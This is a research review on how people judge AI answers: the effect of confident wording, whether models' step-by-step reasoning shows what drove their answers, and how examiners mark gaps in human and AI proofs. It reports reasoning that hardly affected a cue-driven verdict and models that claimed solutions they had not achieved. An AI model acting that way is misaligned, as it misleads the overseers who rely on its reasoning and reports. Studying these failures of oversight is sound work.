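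Participants saw only the opening words of Marvin's reply, without an answer, so they could not have missed an error. They relied on Marvin nearly 90% of the time whether it began with something like "I'm certain it's" or a plain "The answer is". When the opening was hedged, they chose to look the answer up about 90% of the time. These choices reflect only what participants took the wording to imply about Marvin's knowledge, though they had nothing else to go on.

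In another version of the game, people scored points and got feedback after each of 50 rounds. Marvin was confidently wrong five times in the first 20 rounds, but its wording was reliable in the last 30. People scored worse even in those later rounds. A Gricean would expect this, since a listener who no longer assumes that a speaker follows the maxim of Quality learns less from the speaker's tone. *When Should I Trust This?* (2026) reports a similar but smaller effect with displays of a chatbot's confidence. After people learned which answers were right, their trust fell slightly more for answers that had carried a high-confidence display.

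How good the inference is depends on whether models hedge when they lack grounds. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) found that 75.3% of models' wrong answers had no hedge, compared with 88.9% of their right answers. By Bayes' rule, the lack of a hedge should therefore change a reader's odds that an answer is right only slightly:

$$\text{new odds} = \text{old odds} \times \frac{0.889}{0.753} \approx 1.18 \times \text{old odds}.$$

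A reader who began at 50% should move to about 54%. People who learned from other people what a flat statement implies will probably move much further.

Models also rarely indicate when they have guessed what a question meant. In *Wrong with Confidence*, only 5.7% of attempted answers to questions that left out what they referred to began by stating an assumption or mentioning the missing context. The models hedged wrong answers to these questions about as often as wrong answers to complete questions.

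### Saved effort and general impressions

Time pressure alone may explain why the crowd missed so many errors, without any appeal to Grice. Hosking and colleagues paid the error-checkers 60 pence for each pair of answers. Median pay came to more than £13 an hour, which works out at under three minutes to check two answers for seven kinds of error. The researchers had already dropped the three rarest kinds. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* warns that graders short of time may judge by superficial features. If graders look up only what seems doubtful, they will check hedged claims more often than confident ones.

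There is modest direct evidence that graders save themselves work. *Bias in the Loop* (2025) studied people who corrected labels suggested by an AI. Participants had a weak tendency to report fewer errors than there were, which reduced their workload. Paying the best performers more made no meaningful difference.

A halo effect, in which a general impression influences separate judgments, could also explain the missed errors. Hosking and colleagues have evidence that such impressions can lower marks too. In the first experiment, they sometimes swapped in answers that the same model had written for different requests. Graders rated these worse than the other answer in the pair more than 97% of the time, and rightly marked them as less relevant. They also marked them as containing more factual errors and self-contradictions, although they had been instructed to judge facts regardless of the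 request. The researchers suspect that graders decided the answer was bad and then assumed it must contain errors.

The extra factual errors have another possible explanation. Suppose the request is for a description of a toaster, and the swapped answer, written about a kettle, says "It holds 1.7 litres." A reader who takes "it" to mean the toaster will think the sentence false. In that case, conversational inference would make the answer look worse. Self-contradiction doesn't depend on the request, so the extra self-contradictions graders marked are better evidence of a halo effect.

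The second experiment gives some support to each account. The crowd marked repetition in 1.2% of the assertive answers, while the researchers found it in 10.5%. A halo effect or hurried reading can explain that gap, but Grice's account can't, because a confident tone implies nothing about whether a writer repeats things. However, the crowd marked factual errors about equally often in answers with simple and complex words. If any impressive style made an answer seem more accurate, the crowd should have marked fewer errors in the answers with complex words. It may not have done so because complex words, unlike a confident tone, don't imply that the writer has evidence.

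### What people think a model knows

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) compares readers' confidence in an answer with the model's own. A model assigns probabilities to possible answers, which the researchers can read, but a user normally sees only the text. In the paper's illustration, the model gives its answer a probability of 0.46, and a person who reads the explanation gives it 0.95.

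They recruited 301 people, each of whom judged 40 answers from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 or GPT-4o mini. Most of the questions were hard for people without special knowledge. The researchers measured how far confidence was from accuracy by sorting the answers into bands by confidence and averaging the gaps:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\big|\,\text{conf}(B_m) - \text{acc}(B_m)\,\big|$$

Here $B_m$ is the set of answers in band $m$, and $N$ is the total number of answers. If readers are 90% confident in each of a hundred answers and only 60 are right, the error is 0.30. Readers' error on GPT-3.5's answers was about 0.29, mostly because the readers were too confident.

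Readers were also bad at telling right answers from wrong ones. If we pick one right answer and one wrong one at random, the model's confidence is higher for the right one about 75% to 78% of the time. Readers' confidence is higher for the right one only about 59% to 60% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. People who considered themselves knowledgeable about a topic did no better.

The readers' overconfidence alone doesn't show that they inferred anything from the wording. The researchers chose questions on which the models' confidence varied widely, and the models got only 50% to 63% of them right. A reader who thought that chatbots usually get about four in five questions right would have been overconfident before reading any of the answers.

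A second experiment isolated the effect of wording by varying the answers' stated certainty (sure, somewhat sure or not sure) and the length of the explanation (long, short or none). Readers' confidence rose with each step in stated certainty, for every model. It also rose with length, although long explanations (a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model) didn't help people tell right answers from wrong ones any better than a nine-word reply with no reasons.

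Steyvers and colleagues conclude that people read the explanations superficially and used length as a cue. But a Gricean reader could also have a sensible reason to use length, because people who can explain an answer at length usually know something about it. The experiment doesn't separate these possibilities. The people who judged GPT-4o mini's short answers were told not to look anything up, so if they complied, stated certainty raised their confidence for some reason other than discouraging a search.

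The researchers also simulated a model whose wording matched its confidence, by keeping only the judgments where the two agreed. Readers were then better calibrated and better at spotting wrong answers. But they still didn't answer more of the multiple-choice questions correctly, because recognising a doubtful answer didn't tell them the right one.

### Newer experiments and expert readers

Nobody seems to have repeated the full 2023 experiment with current models and expert graders, but several newer studies repeat parts of it. In *Critical or Compliant?* (Park, Deng and colleagues, 2025), 800 people each read one AI explanation of a moral judgment about a picture and a short text. Three quarters of the explanation types contained a planted fault. The researchers varied the tone by changing a few words, such as "might" or "definitely".

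| Tone | Said there was an error | Agreed with the verdict (1–7) | Trusted the system (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedged | 50.4% | 3.70 | 2.56 |
| Neutral | 47.0% | 3.85 | 2.70 |
| Confident | 40.5% | 3.78 | 2.70 |

Readers reported fewer errors when the tone was confident, as in the 2023 experiment. The percentages appear to include the explanations that had no errors, where 15.5% of readers still reported one, so part of the drop may come from fewer false alarms.

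The tone had no reliable effect on trust. This is some evidence against the Gricean account, because readers who infer from a confident tone that the system is competent should trust it more. The result fits better with the idea that a confident tone makes people look less carefully. However, the question was whether they would trust the system with similar moral judgments, and people may decide that by whether they agree with its verdict. Agreement and trust were closely correlated.

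Denecke and Gabarron (2026), in *But it sounded confident*, found that tone made little difference when 115 people judged a chatbot's medical advice. Their participants thought the chatbot sounded confident even when its wording was tentative, so the result may reflect weak hedges more than the effect of confidence. The researchers also didn't vary tone and accuracy independently. As in the earlier studies, some participants missed errors, and between 11% and 36% agreed that each piece of inaccurate advice was accurate.

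Experts have more knowledge to check an answer against. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, gave 101 radiologists 20 cases each, most with advice from GPT-4. Some saw a single diagnosis, some a list of five possible diagnoses with reasons, and some a step-by-step explanation. When the model's diagnosis was wrong, radiologists who saw the step-by-step explanation gave the same diagnosis about 30% of the time, while those who saw the list gave the model's first choice 63% to 80% of the time. Both formats ran to about 200 words, so length alone doesn't explain the difference.

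Step-by-step explanations also led to the most accurate diagnoses, 12.2 percentage points above radiologists without AI. Better advice may explain part of that advantage, because GPT-4 was right more often in that format. The advantage remained after a statistical adjustment for this, but not in a stricter check limited to cases where the formats were equally right or wrong. Spitzer's team didn't vary the tone.

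Experts can also follow wrong advice that has no tone. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions supposedly from a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct. When later ones were wrong, the proportion of correct ratings fell from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced radiologists, and from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced ones. The suggestions were only categories on a standard scale, so the radiologists must have relied on the system's record or reputation, or looked less carefully. According to the review, none of the studies it found directly tested whether confident language makes such mistakes more likely.

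Experts don't always check answers either. In *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (2026), only one of ten experts who judged answers about scholarly papers set out to check the citations. Most of the experts preferred that the system admit it lacked information rather than attempt an unreliable answer. Crowdworkers may feel differently, since Zhou and colleagues found a bias against expressions of uncertainty in the human preference data that developers use for training.

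### Separating inferred competence from a failure to check

A grader who believes that a model knows its subject has less reason to check its answers, but a grader in a hurry may also check very little. A record of which facts graders looked up therefore can't show whether trust or haste kept them from checking. Records of reading have a similar limit. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) tracked where people looked while they chose between two answers. That method could show that a grader skipped the line about prune plums, but not whether a grader who read the line believed it out of trust or haste.

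Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026), in *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*, showed 210 people recordings of a puzzle in which a human tells an AI which piece to place. The AI often repeated the human's description, such as "the pink piece", even when several pieces fitted it. People who saw only these messages, with no board to check them against, accepted 78% of the wrong moves and couldn't tell wrong moves from right ones.

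People had no way to check the moves, so laziness alone doesn't explain why they accepted wrong ones. When the researchers added a precise description of each piece, and a hedge on moves the researchers knew were wrong, people accepted only 36% of the wrong moves and still accepted 74% of the right ones. They caught errors about as well as people who could see the board. Hedges based on the AI's own uncertainty didn't improve decisions, because that uncertainty poorly predicted which moves were wrong.

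A researcher could test the three explanations by varying what graders know about one confident but wrong written answer, because the explanations predict different results.

| Change | If graders infer that the model has grounds | If graders skip the check | If a halo is at work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody can look anything up | A confident tone still raises the score | Tone stops mattering | A confident tone still raises the score |
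| The correct fact appears beside the answer | Tone stops mattering | Tone stops mattering | Tone may still raise the score |
| A note says that the model wrote from memory and consulted no source | The score drops | Little change, unless the note prompts a check | Little change |
| Graders say what they think the answer was based on | They name a source or a check | They have no particular idea | They have no particular idea |

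The results from Marvin's unfinished replies and GPT-4o mini's short answers belong in the first row. Tone mattered in both, which points to either inference or a halo effect. The third row could distinguish between the two, because a note about how the model produced the sloe gin recipe removes only the reason to think that somebody had looked up what sloes are, and leaves the recipe's tone and layout unchanged.

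For the last row, graders should say what they thought the recipe was based on before anyone tells them about the prune plums, because people who have just learned of an error may falsely remember having doubts.

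## Readers who reconstruct how an AI reached its answer

Many current models write out step-by-step reasoning before they answer. An overseer who wants to know where the sloe gin recipe came from can look there for a source or a check, instead of guessing from the recipe's tone. To do so, the overseer has to assume that the reasoning text records how the model reached its answer.

In *State over Tokens*, Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025) explain how reasoning text could help a model without being a record of how it reached its answer. They imagine a person who has to solve a problem on a whiteboard but loses her memory every ten seconds. Before each reset, she can read the board and add one word. She would write down the intermediate results she needed to continue, but not necessarily how she got them, and she might use abbreviations only she understood. A visitor could find a sensible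 solution on the board and still be wrong about how she had reached it. A language model is in a similar position, because the text so far is all it carries forward from one word to the next.

The analogy shows only that readers could make mistakes. Earlier in 2025, three of the four researchers had tested whether readers do make them by asking people which sentences in a reasoning text influenced later ones.

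### Deleting a sentence to see what changes

The researchers needed to know which sentences really had an influence, so they measured it by deletion:

1. They split a reasoning text into sentences and chose one as the target.
2. They deleted one earlier sentence and left the rest of the text before the target as it was.
3. They had the model write the target sentence again, always taking the likeliest next word so that chance couldn't change the wording.
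4. They had a language model rate, from 1 to 10, how similar the new sentence was to the original in meaning and in its role in the solution.
5. If the meaning had changed substantially, they counted the target as dependent on the deleted sentence.

Participants read the text up to the target sentence, then chose which of four earlier sentences, if removed, would make the AI write something significantly different. Only one of the four had passed the deletion test. As a hint, participants also saw the beginning of the replacement sentence.

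In one question, Kylar buys 16 glasses that cost $5 each, except that every second glass costs 60% of that price. The model calculates that a pair costs $8 and eight pairs cost $64, then writes the target sentence, "Wait, is that right?" The four choices were "Okay, let's see", the sentence giving the prices, a remark that every other glass is cheaper, and the calculation that 60% of $5 is $3. At least half of the participants picked the calculation. The correct choice was "Okay, let's see", because without it the model skipped the target sentence and wrote "Therefore, the total cost should be..."

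Another question is about James, who runs three 60-metre sprints three times a week, for a weekly total of 3 × 3 × 60 = 540 metres. The correct choice for the sentence that mattered was "let me break this down step by step", though a reader would expect it to contain one of those numbers.

Eighty people answered 50 such questions about grade-school arithmetic, using reasoning texts from two models, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B. They got 29% right on average, compared with the 25% expected from guessing. The best participant scored 48%.

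Pooling the participants' answers helped little. At least half of the participants agreed on an answer for 25 of the questions, and that answer was right for ten of them (40%). The abstract gives 42%, but 42% of 25 is not a whole number. Guessing would get about six right, so even this small advantage could be luck.

Neither education nor experience with AI made a measurable difference to accuracy. People with a background in science or engineering averaged 28%, and the others 30%. People with master's degrees scored 29%, and those with bachelor's degrees 28%. The 68 people who already knew about reasoning text did no better than the 12 who didn't, and frequent users of AI did no better than occasional ones. Participants spent a median of 44 seconds on each question, and those who took longer were no more accurate.

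### Right about the logic, wrong about the cause

The participants' agreement suggests that they inferred a coherent account from the text rather than guessing, much as Garfinkel's students interpreted random answers as coherent advice. But the participants' account may have described the arithmetic correctly. One sentence logically supports another if it supplies a fact or step that the other needs. It causally influences the other if the model would have written something else without it, and the deletion test measures only this causal influence.

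A question about sheep shows how readers can misjudge which earlier sentence a step in a model's reasoning depends on. Seattle has 20 sheep, Charleston has four times as many as Seattle, and Toulouse has twice as many as Charleston. The target sentence gives Charleston's number as 4 multiplied by 20, which requires both Seattle's number and the "four times". Most participants chose the first sentence stating that Charleston has four times as many. The target does use that fact, but the answer counted as wrong because the model had repeated the fact just before the target, so deleting the first mention changed nothing important.

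The correct choice was "Seattle has 20 sheep". Here too, the model had already stated the number in an earlier sentence, yet deleting the later mention made it reason about Toulouse instead. So the effect of a deletion doesn't depend only on whether the fact is still available elsewhere.

A change of wording also does not show that the answer depended on the deleted sentence. In the glasses problem, the model had already written $64 when it reached the target sentence. Removing "Okay, let's see" determined whether it stopped to check itself, but that does not mean the price of the glasses depended on that phrase. The effect could also be small. Because the model always chose the most likely next word, a deletion that lowered the probability of "Wait" from 51% to 49% could have replaced the whole sentence.

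Participants scored 38% on DeepSeek-R1's texts and 21% on Qwen's. Random guessing would score about 25% on both, so something in Qwen's texts may have drawn participants towards the wrong sentences. This would happen if participants looked for logical support and the influential sentence was often a filler phrase. But with only about 25 questions per model, the low score may just reflect which questions the researchers happened to choose.

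The study's instructions did ask what the AI would have written, so participants who answered based on logical support answered a different question. The study had no second group that marked which sentence the target follows from. If such a group did well, we would know that people can follow the argument but can't tell from it what influenced the model.

Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, avoid some of the problems with deletion by measuring how much each step changes the chance of the final answer. They stop the model before a step, let it finish many times, and count how often it reaches the answer it originally gave. Then they do the same after the step. If $s$ is the text so far and $a$ is the next step, the step's importance is

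$$A(s,a) = Q(s,a) - V(s),$$

where $V(s)$ is the chance of reaching that answer before the step and $Q(s,a)$ is the chance after it. In one geometry problem, a sentence suspecting an error in the position of point A raised the chance from about 52% to 94%. An earlier sentence suspecting an error in the problem setup had no effect. Both begin with "Alternatively, maybe", and a reader would have trouble saying why one should matter more.

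This measure can also give a logically necessary step an importance of zero. Du and colleagues give the example of a model working out whether a compound logical statement is true. The model may need to evaluate one part first, but if it would reliably do so anyway, writing that step down doesn't change the chance of a right answer.

Steps that moved the chance by more than ten percentage points were rare, making up about 2% of all steps in the small model studied most closely. AI judges, rather than people, tried to find those steps from the text. The best judge without special training scored about a ninth of the maximum that measurement noise allowed. Judges trained for the task reached about half of that maximum on texts ending in a wrong answer, but only 10% to 20% on texts ending in a right one. So the difficulty is probably not just a human failing or a side effect of deleting sentences.

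Easy problems also had fewer influential steps than competition problems. The deletion study used easy arithmetic so that participants could concentrate on the links between sentences. That was sensible, but a model may have practically solved such problems before it starts writing.

### When the text does carry the answer

Readers should do better on tasks where each step needs the result of the one before. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026), in *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, gave two small Qwen3 models chains of made-up facts to look up, with invented names such as "Grunkum". Each model had to state the result of each lookup before giving its answer. The researchers then replaced the model's internal activity (the numbers it computes while processing text) at the words where it had stated a result with the activity it produced when the lookup led to a different name.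 If the model was using the stated result, its final answer should change to a different name that the researchers knew in advance.

In the larger model, the answer changed to the predicted name for 77% of the steps. The same replacement at random places in the text produced that change only 11% of the time. The smaller model used 55% of its stated steps, and the share fell from 68% in chains of two lookups to 30% in chains of six. An overseer who assumed that the model used a step it stated would usually be right about the larger model, but usually wrong about the smaller one on long chains.

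The researchers also tried editing the written name. In the larger model this gave 88%, about 11 points more than the internal test on the same items. They suggest that a model can react to an edit because the text has become inconsistent. This is one reason that tests that alter the text, such as deletion, may not directly measure what a model normally relies on.

Reasoning text can also help predict what a model will do next. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), language models predicted another model's behaviour 4 to 11 percentage points more accurately when they saw that model's explanations of itself, and the paper reached the same conclusion about reasoning text. The predictors were again models, which may pick up patterns that people miss.

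But a model's reasoning can look much the same when it has little effect on the answer. Du and colleagues gave a small model 100 stories in which most people thought the writer had behaved badly, sometimes adding a cue that the writer was not in the wrong. The model judged the writer not in the wrong 95% of the time with the cue and 37% of the time without it. The share of its reasoning texts with at least one step that clearly changed the chance of the verdict fell from 58% without the cue to 15% with it. In the other 85%, an overseer would read a moral argument that had hardly affected the verdict it supported.

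### Checking an argument and noticing its gaps

An overseer who doesn't know what drove a model can still use its reasoning text by checking whether the argument holds up. *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (Lim, Shin and Hong, 2026) tested how well 50 people recruited from university classes could check the argument and how well they could tell what drove the model. Participants compared six ways of laying out GPT-5's reasoning, including plain step-by-step text.

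When the researchers planted an error in the plain text, participants identified the faulty step 95.5% of the time, and they reported errors in 7.7% of the correct texts. They agreed much less on how the argument fit together. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, they reached 0.30 on which step led most directly to the answer and 0.07 on which step introduced an important supporting fact.

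These texts were only about four steps long, and the errors were wrong calculations or false premises that a reader could point to. A missing premise is harder to see. In the experiment on moral judgments described earlier, Park and colleagues planted three kinds of fault in the reasoning and asked readers whether it contained an error. The agreement and trust ratings run from 1 to 7.

| Reasoning text | Said there was an error | Agreed with the verdict | Trusted the system |
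|---|---|---|---|
| No planted fault | 15.5% | 4.21 | 3.23 |
| Missing premise or step | 39.4% | 4.00 | 2.86 |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 3.52 | 2.33 |
| Invented detail | 66.3% | 3.38 | 2.22 |

Park and colleagues suggest that readers may have thought the missing premise too obvious to state. An argument with an unstated premise is called an enthymeme, and people often supply the premise themselves, in written proofs as well as in conversation. The question put to readers can't distinguish those who supplied the premise from those who missed an error. In some cases, the model may also have reasonably left the premise out because it was obvious, as a person would.

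Across all the faulty texts, readers who reported no error rated their trust in the system at 3.12, almost as high as readers of sound texts did. Those who reported an error rated it at 1.99. Missing an error may have kept trust high, but people who already trusted the system may also have checked less carefully for errors.

### Whether reasoning text makes people trust the answer

The deletion study collected no ratings of quality or trust, so it can't show whether a mistaken idea of how the model reached its answers leads people to think better of them. Other experiments have measured trust but haven't tested how readers thought the model reached its answers.

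In *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (Chen, Gao and Liang, 2025), 752 people decided which job candidates to hire, with advice from an AI. In the second half, participants saw a third rating for each candidate's personality fit, and the researchers told them that the AI didn't have it. Those who saw only the message "AI is thinking" agreed with the advice 77.3% of the time. Those who also saw its reasoning agreed about 81.5% of the time, and the length of the reasoning made little difference.

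All the participants had decided for themselves before seeing the advice, and all knew that the AI had been "thinking", so the displayed text itself must have made the difference. People may have found the AI's argument from the other two ratings convincing and given too little weight to the third, without being misled about the AI's methods. The extra rating improved accuracy by 18.2 percentage points for people who saw no reasoning and by 15.0 points for those who saw the long version. Part of that difference may arise because the second group was already slightly more accurate, since seeing the reasoning had helped a little in the first half, when participants knew no more than the AI.

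Other results are more favorable to reasoning text. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) showed high-school graduates AI answers to difficult entrance-exam questions in science and mathematics. Half of the answers were wrong. People who saw DeepSeek-R1's full reasoning accepted 75% of the right answers, compared with 60% for those who saw the answer alone. Both groups accepted 54% of the wrong answers. The researchers conclude that reasoning text persuades people whether or not the answer is right, but in these figures acceptance rose only for right answers. Each group had only 25 people, which is too few to be confident in either interpretation.

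Participants also rated whether what they saw helped them understand how the AI reached its answer. They said it did for 56.5% of the reasoning texts, but for 83% of the explanations that a different model wrote afterwards to defend the answer. Those explanations couldn't record how the first model worked, so people's feeling that they understood is poor evidence that they did. When participants found the reasoning text helpful, they accepted the answer 87% of the time. Feeling that they understood the AI may have convinced them, or they may have called the text helpful because they had already accepted the answer.

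Asking readers to predict what the model will do next is a better test of their understanding. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) asked 28 people to predict GPT-4's answers to follow-up questions, first from its original answer alone and then with its explanation. Some explanations were step-by-step reasoning and others were justifications written after the answer. With the explanations, average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5, while accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%. Participants always saw the explanations second, so practice may account for some of the added confidence.

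Explanations helped most when they stated a rule that also settled the follow-up question. One participant read that US programmes give free or cheaper school lunches to eligible students, and used this to work out how GPT-4 would answer a question about guaranteed lunches. Another participant read an explanation that compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, concluded that GPT-4 would call police work dangerous, and changed a correct prediction to a wrong one.

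## Examiners who fill gaps in mathematical proofs

Park and colleagues couldn't tell whether readers of an argument with a missing premise had supplied it or overlooked the gap. Mathematical proofs are better for studying this because a missing step has a definite place in the argument, and an expert can usually say what belongs there. Examiners also read proofs to find faults, so they should be less likely than other readers to fill gaps.

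### Why proofs have gaps

A proof that stated every step would be unreadable, so mathematicians leave out what they expect readers to supply. *Argumentation in Mathematical Practice* (2023) cites the philosopher Don Fallis, who points out that many gaps in proofs are intentional and that verifying a proof means checking those gaps. A reader who can't fill a gap may reject an otherwise good proof.

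Fallis calls a gap enthymematic if the author worked out the step and then omitted it for an audience that doesn't need it. He calls a gap untraversed if the author never verified the step. The two look the same on the page. *Deep Disagreement in Mathematics* (2022) adds that untraversed gaps seldom do harm. Andersen interviewed mathematicians about these gaps and concluded that even the ones in published proofs that nobody has ever checked are "quite innocent", though not necessarily few.

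An examiner is marking the writer, and so has to decide whether the writer could have filled a gap in the proof. This matters less to someone who wants to use the theorem, who only needs to know that the gap can be filled. Examiners also have no earlier readers to rely on. Weber and Mejia-Ramos (2011), in *Why and how mathematicians read proofs*, found that mathematicians reading published work sometimes rely on the authority of colleagues who have already read the proof.

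### One proof, two marks

Here is a short proof that if $n^2+1$ is a prime greater than 5, then $n$ ends in 0, 4 or 6.

1. A prime greater than 5 is odd, so $n^2$ is even, and therefore $n$ is even.
2. The last digit of $n$ is therefore 0, 2, 4, 6 or 8.
3. It cannot be 2 or 8, which leaves 0, 4 and 6.

The third step gives no reason, but a competent reader can quickly find one. If $n$ ends in 2 or 8, then $n^2$ ends in 4, so $n^2+1$ ends in 5 and is divisible by 5. Since it is greater than 5, it isn't prime. Suppose an examiner has ten marks to give.

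| What the proof must establish | Marks available | Marked as written | Marked as completed by the reader |
|---|---|---|---|
| $n$ is even | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Five last digits are possible | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 and 8 are ruled out | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Total | 10 | 5 | 10 |

The inflation is five marks, and the proof doesn't show whether the writer deserves them. The same third step could come from a writer who did the calculation and thought it too easy to include, or from one who tried 8, 12 and 18, got 65, 145 and 325, noticed that none of them is prime, and assumed that the pattern continues.

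Some marking rules avoid the question because they depend only on what the reader can do. The instructions in *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (2026) tell a checker to ignore routine algebra that a competent reader can fill in mechanically, and to flag a gap only if the rest of the proof depends on it and a competent reader could not fill it by standard methods. The proof above would probably pass. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) tests each step by trying to expand it into a more detailed derivation, and treats failure as a sign of a gap or flaw. Both are good ways to find out whether a theorem has been proved, but the writer may have been guessing at a step even if the checker can expand it.

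### The same proof from a colleague and from a student

*How mathematicians assign points to student proofs* (Miller, Infante and Weber, 2018) studied how examiners treat such gaps. Nine research mathematicians at one university in the eastern United States read proofs of three propositions, including the one about last digits. The researchers had written a complete and an incomplete proof of each proposition, at the level of an introductory proof course. The incomplete versions left out small pieces, such as the definition of a new variable.

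The mathematicians first saw the incomplete proofs presented as a colleague's lecture material and said whether they were correct. They then saw the same proofs presented as a student's work and marked them out of ten, along with the complete versions. Finally, they answered general questions about teaching and marking proofs.

In *The role of authorial context in mathematicians' evaluations of proof*, Davies, Miller and Infante (2021) went back to the interviews to look for reasons for the 2018 result. By their summary, mathematicians often gave full marks to a proof by an instructor but different marks to the same proof by a student. One participant admitted to reading the instructor's proof on the assumption that it would be "correct and good". Five said its gaps were not much of a problem, and some even liked them, because a gap in a lecture makes students think.

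Several participants judged a gap by what they believed about the writer. One would accept the incomplete proof of the second proposition from a student advanced enough to take real analysis, but would find it less convincing from a beginner. Another did not mind that the student went straight from "$n^2$ is even" to "$n$ is even", because anyone who wrote that "wouldn't say it without understanding it". A third said that "sometimes we assume people mean what we think they mean", and that students then get away with gaps.

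Experts do fill gaps in other people's proofs, and some then give full marks. According to Davies and colleagues, every participant could follow the incomplete proofs and judge whether they were valid. But it's hard to say how closely the participants' marks reflected their beliefs about the student's understanding, because all nine also mentioned the requirements an instructor had set. One would have given both versions of a proof full credit unless the course was teaching notation. Three said they would be more forgiving in an exam than in homework, partly because students in an exam are short of time.

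Changing the author also changes the proof's purpose. A lecturer's proof is meant to explain, while a student's is meant to demonstrate understanding, so an examiner could reasonably demand more from the student without thinking any less of them. The participants always read the colleague's version first and could easily have guessed what the researchers were varying. The study shows that examiners give credit based on their beliefs about the writer, but it can't show whether that credit was deserved, because the researchers wrote the proofs themselves and there was no real student whose ability to fill the gaps could be checked.

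### How much expert markers disagree

Examiners differ even when they know they are marking students. In *Mathematics Professors' Evaluation of Students' Proofs* (2016), Robert Moore had four professors mark seven student proofs, each out of ten, and their marks differed by at least three points on more than half of the proofs. Moore attributes the spread to slips in performance, the professors' general disposition towards grading, their judgments of how serious an error was and how much the student understood, and the context. Different beliefs about the student therefore explain only part of the disagreement, since a severe marker and a lenient one can agree on what the student knew and still give different marks.

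Graders can disagree even when they share a rubric. *Evaluating AI Grading on Real-World Handwritten College Mathematics* (2026) reports that two reviewers who used the same rubric on 171 answers gave the same score about 45% of the time. Mathematicians may agree more on the simpler question of whether a proof is valid, but the evidence is mixed. Davies and colleagues cite one study in which mathematicians disagreed about several proofs, and applied mathematicians were more willing than pure mathematicians to accept an argument. A later study with a similar task found substantial agreement, except on unusual cases such as proofs that relied on a computer or a diagram.

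### How people have marked AI proofs

In *Proof or Bluff?*, Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025) had eleven models attempt each of the six problems from the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO) four times. The four judges had either competed for their countries at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) or reached the last stage of team selection. Two of them independently marked each solution out of seven, using a scheme written for that problem.

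The scheme for the first problem shows how such marking can prevent repair. Solvers have to prove a property of the digits of $n^k$ in base $2n$. The scheme gives one point for a formula for each digit, three for rearranging it, two for a bound and one for finishing. A solution doesn't get the last point if it hasn't proved that $n^k$ has at most $k$ digits, although the proof takes one line, since $n^k < (2n)^k$, and any judge could have supplied it.

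The best model averaged 12.6 points out of 42. That score is now out of date, but the judges' comments on how the models wrote are still useful. Models often treated critical steps as trivial, and o3-mini frequently did so when the whole proof depended on them. Petrov and colleagues observe that human contestants typically know whether they have solved a problem, but the models almost always claimed that they had. The paper doesn't report how often the two judges of a solution agreed.

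In *The Open Proof Corpus* (Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues, 2025), thirteen judges with similar backgrounds marked 5,062 proofs by six models as correct or incorrect. A proof counted as correct if it would have earned at least five points out of seven, so judges could forgive a small calculation error, a missing edge case that was easy to settle, or a skipped step that followed without much reasoning. They had to reject a proof that called a step trivial when it wasn't immediately obvious why.

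The instructions also told judges to assume that if a model skipped a step, it did not know how to derive it. The researchers had told the models not to skip steps, and had warned them that judges would take an unexplained step as one the model could not explain. Under those conditions the assumption is good Gricean reasoning, like the inference that B doesn't know which French town C lives in, because a writer who was asked for every step and left one out may not have known how to derive it.

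About 10% of the proofs went to two judges, who agreed on 90.4% of them. If each judge errs independently with probability $p$, two judges agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

$$0.904 = (1-p)^2 + p^2,$$

which gives an error rate of about 5%. Most disagreements arose because one judge had overlooked an error. Mistakes of that kind can happen only on wrong proofs, which make up nearly 60% of the collection. If all the mistakes were of that kind, and $q$ is the chance that a judge accepts a wrong proof, then

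$$0.096 \approx 0.6 \times 2q(1-q),$$

and $q$ is about 9%. The overall rate of 5% would then hide a noticeably higher rate of false positives.

Both calculations assume that the judges err independently. If two judges fill the same gap in the same way, they agree, and the formula counts them as right. Comparing judges' marks can therefore reveal carelessness, but it is a poor way to detect repair, because experts with the same training tend to supply the same missing step.

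*QEDBENCH* (Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues, 2026) had 48 experts mark five models' proofs of 272 university mathematics problems. Two experts marked each problem where possible, and a third settled disagreements. The strongest model, Gemini 3.0 Pro, passed on 86.4% of the problems. Markers in the three studies had quite different rules about omitted steps.

| Study | Scale | Rule for omitted steps |
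|---|---|---|
| Petrov and colleagues | 0 to 7 | A separate scheme for each problem says which steps earn points |
| Dekoninck and colleagues | Correct or incorrect | Forgive small omissions, but assume that the model can't derive a step it calls trivial |
| Gonzalez and colleagues | 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75, 0.9 or 1 | Allow implicit steps that are trivial to a specialist, and give 0.9 for an oversight in presentation |

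Under the third rule, the experts seem to have filled some gaps. In complex analysis, they scored proofs about 0.14 higher on average than DeepSeek-V3 and 0.15 higher than Grok 4, two of the seven AI judges. Gonzalez and colleagues suggest that the AI judges required steps in standard calculations to be written out, while the experts let them go unstated, which would be in line with the experts' instructions.

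The same experts penalized models heavily for skipping the central part of a proof. They routinely deducted between 0.5 and 0.75 when a model cited an advanced theorem instead of giving the main derivation, or assumed without justification that something was finite. In one problem about algorithms, models assumed that the graph was finite so that an induction would end, although the problem concerned arbitrary graphs. Across all subjects, the experts passed 67.7% of the proofs, fewer than the AI judge with the closest pass rate.

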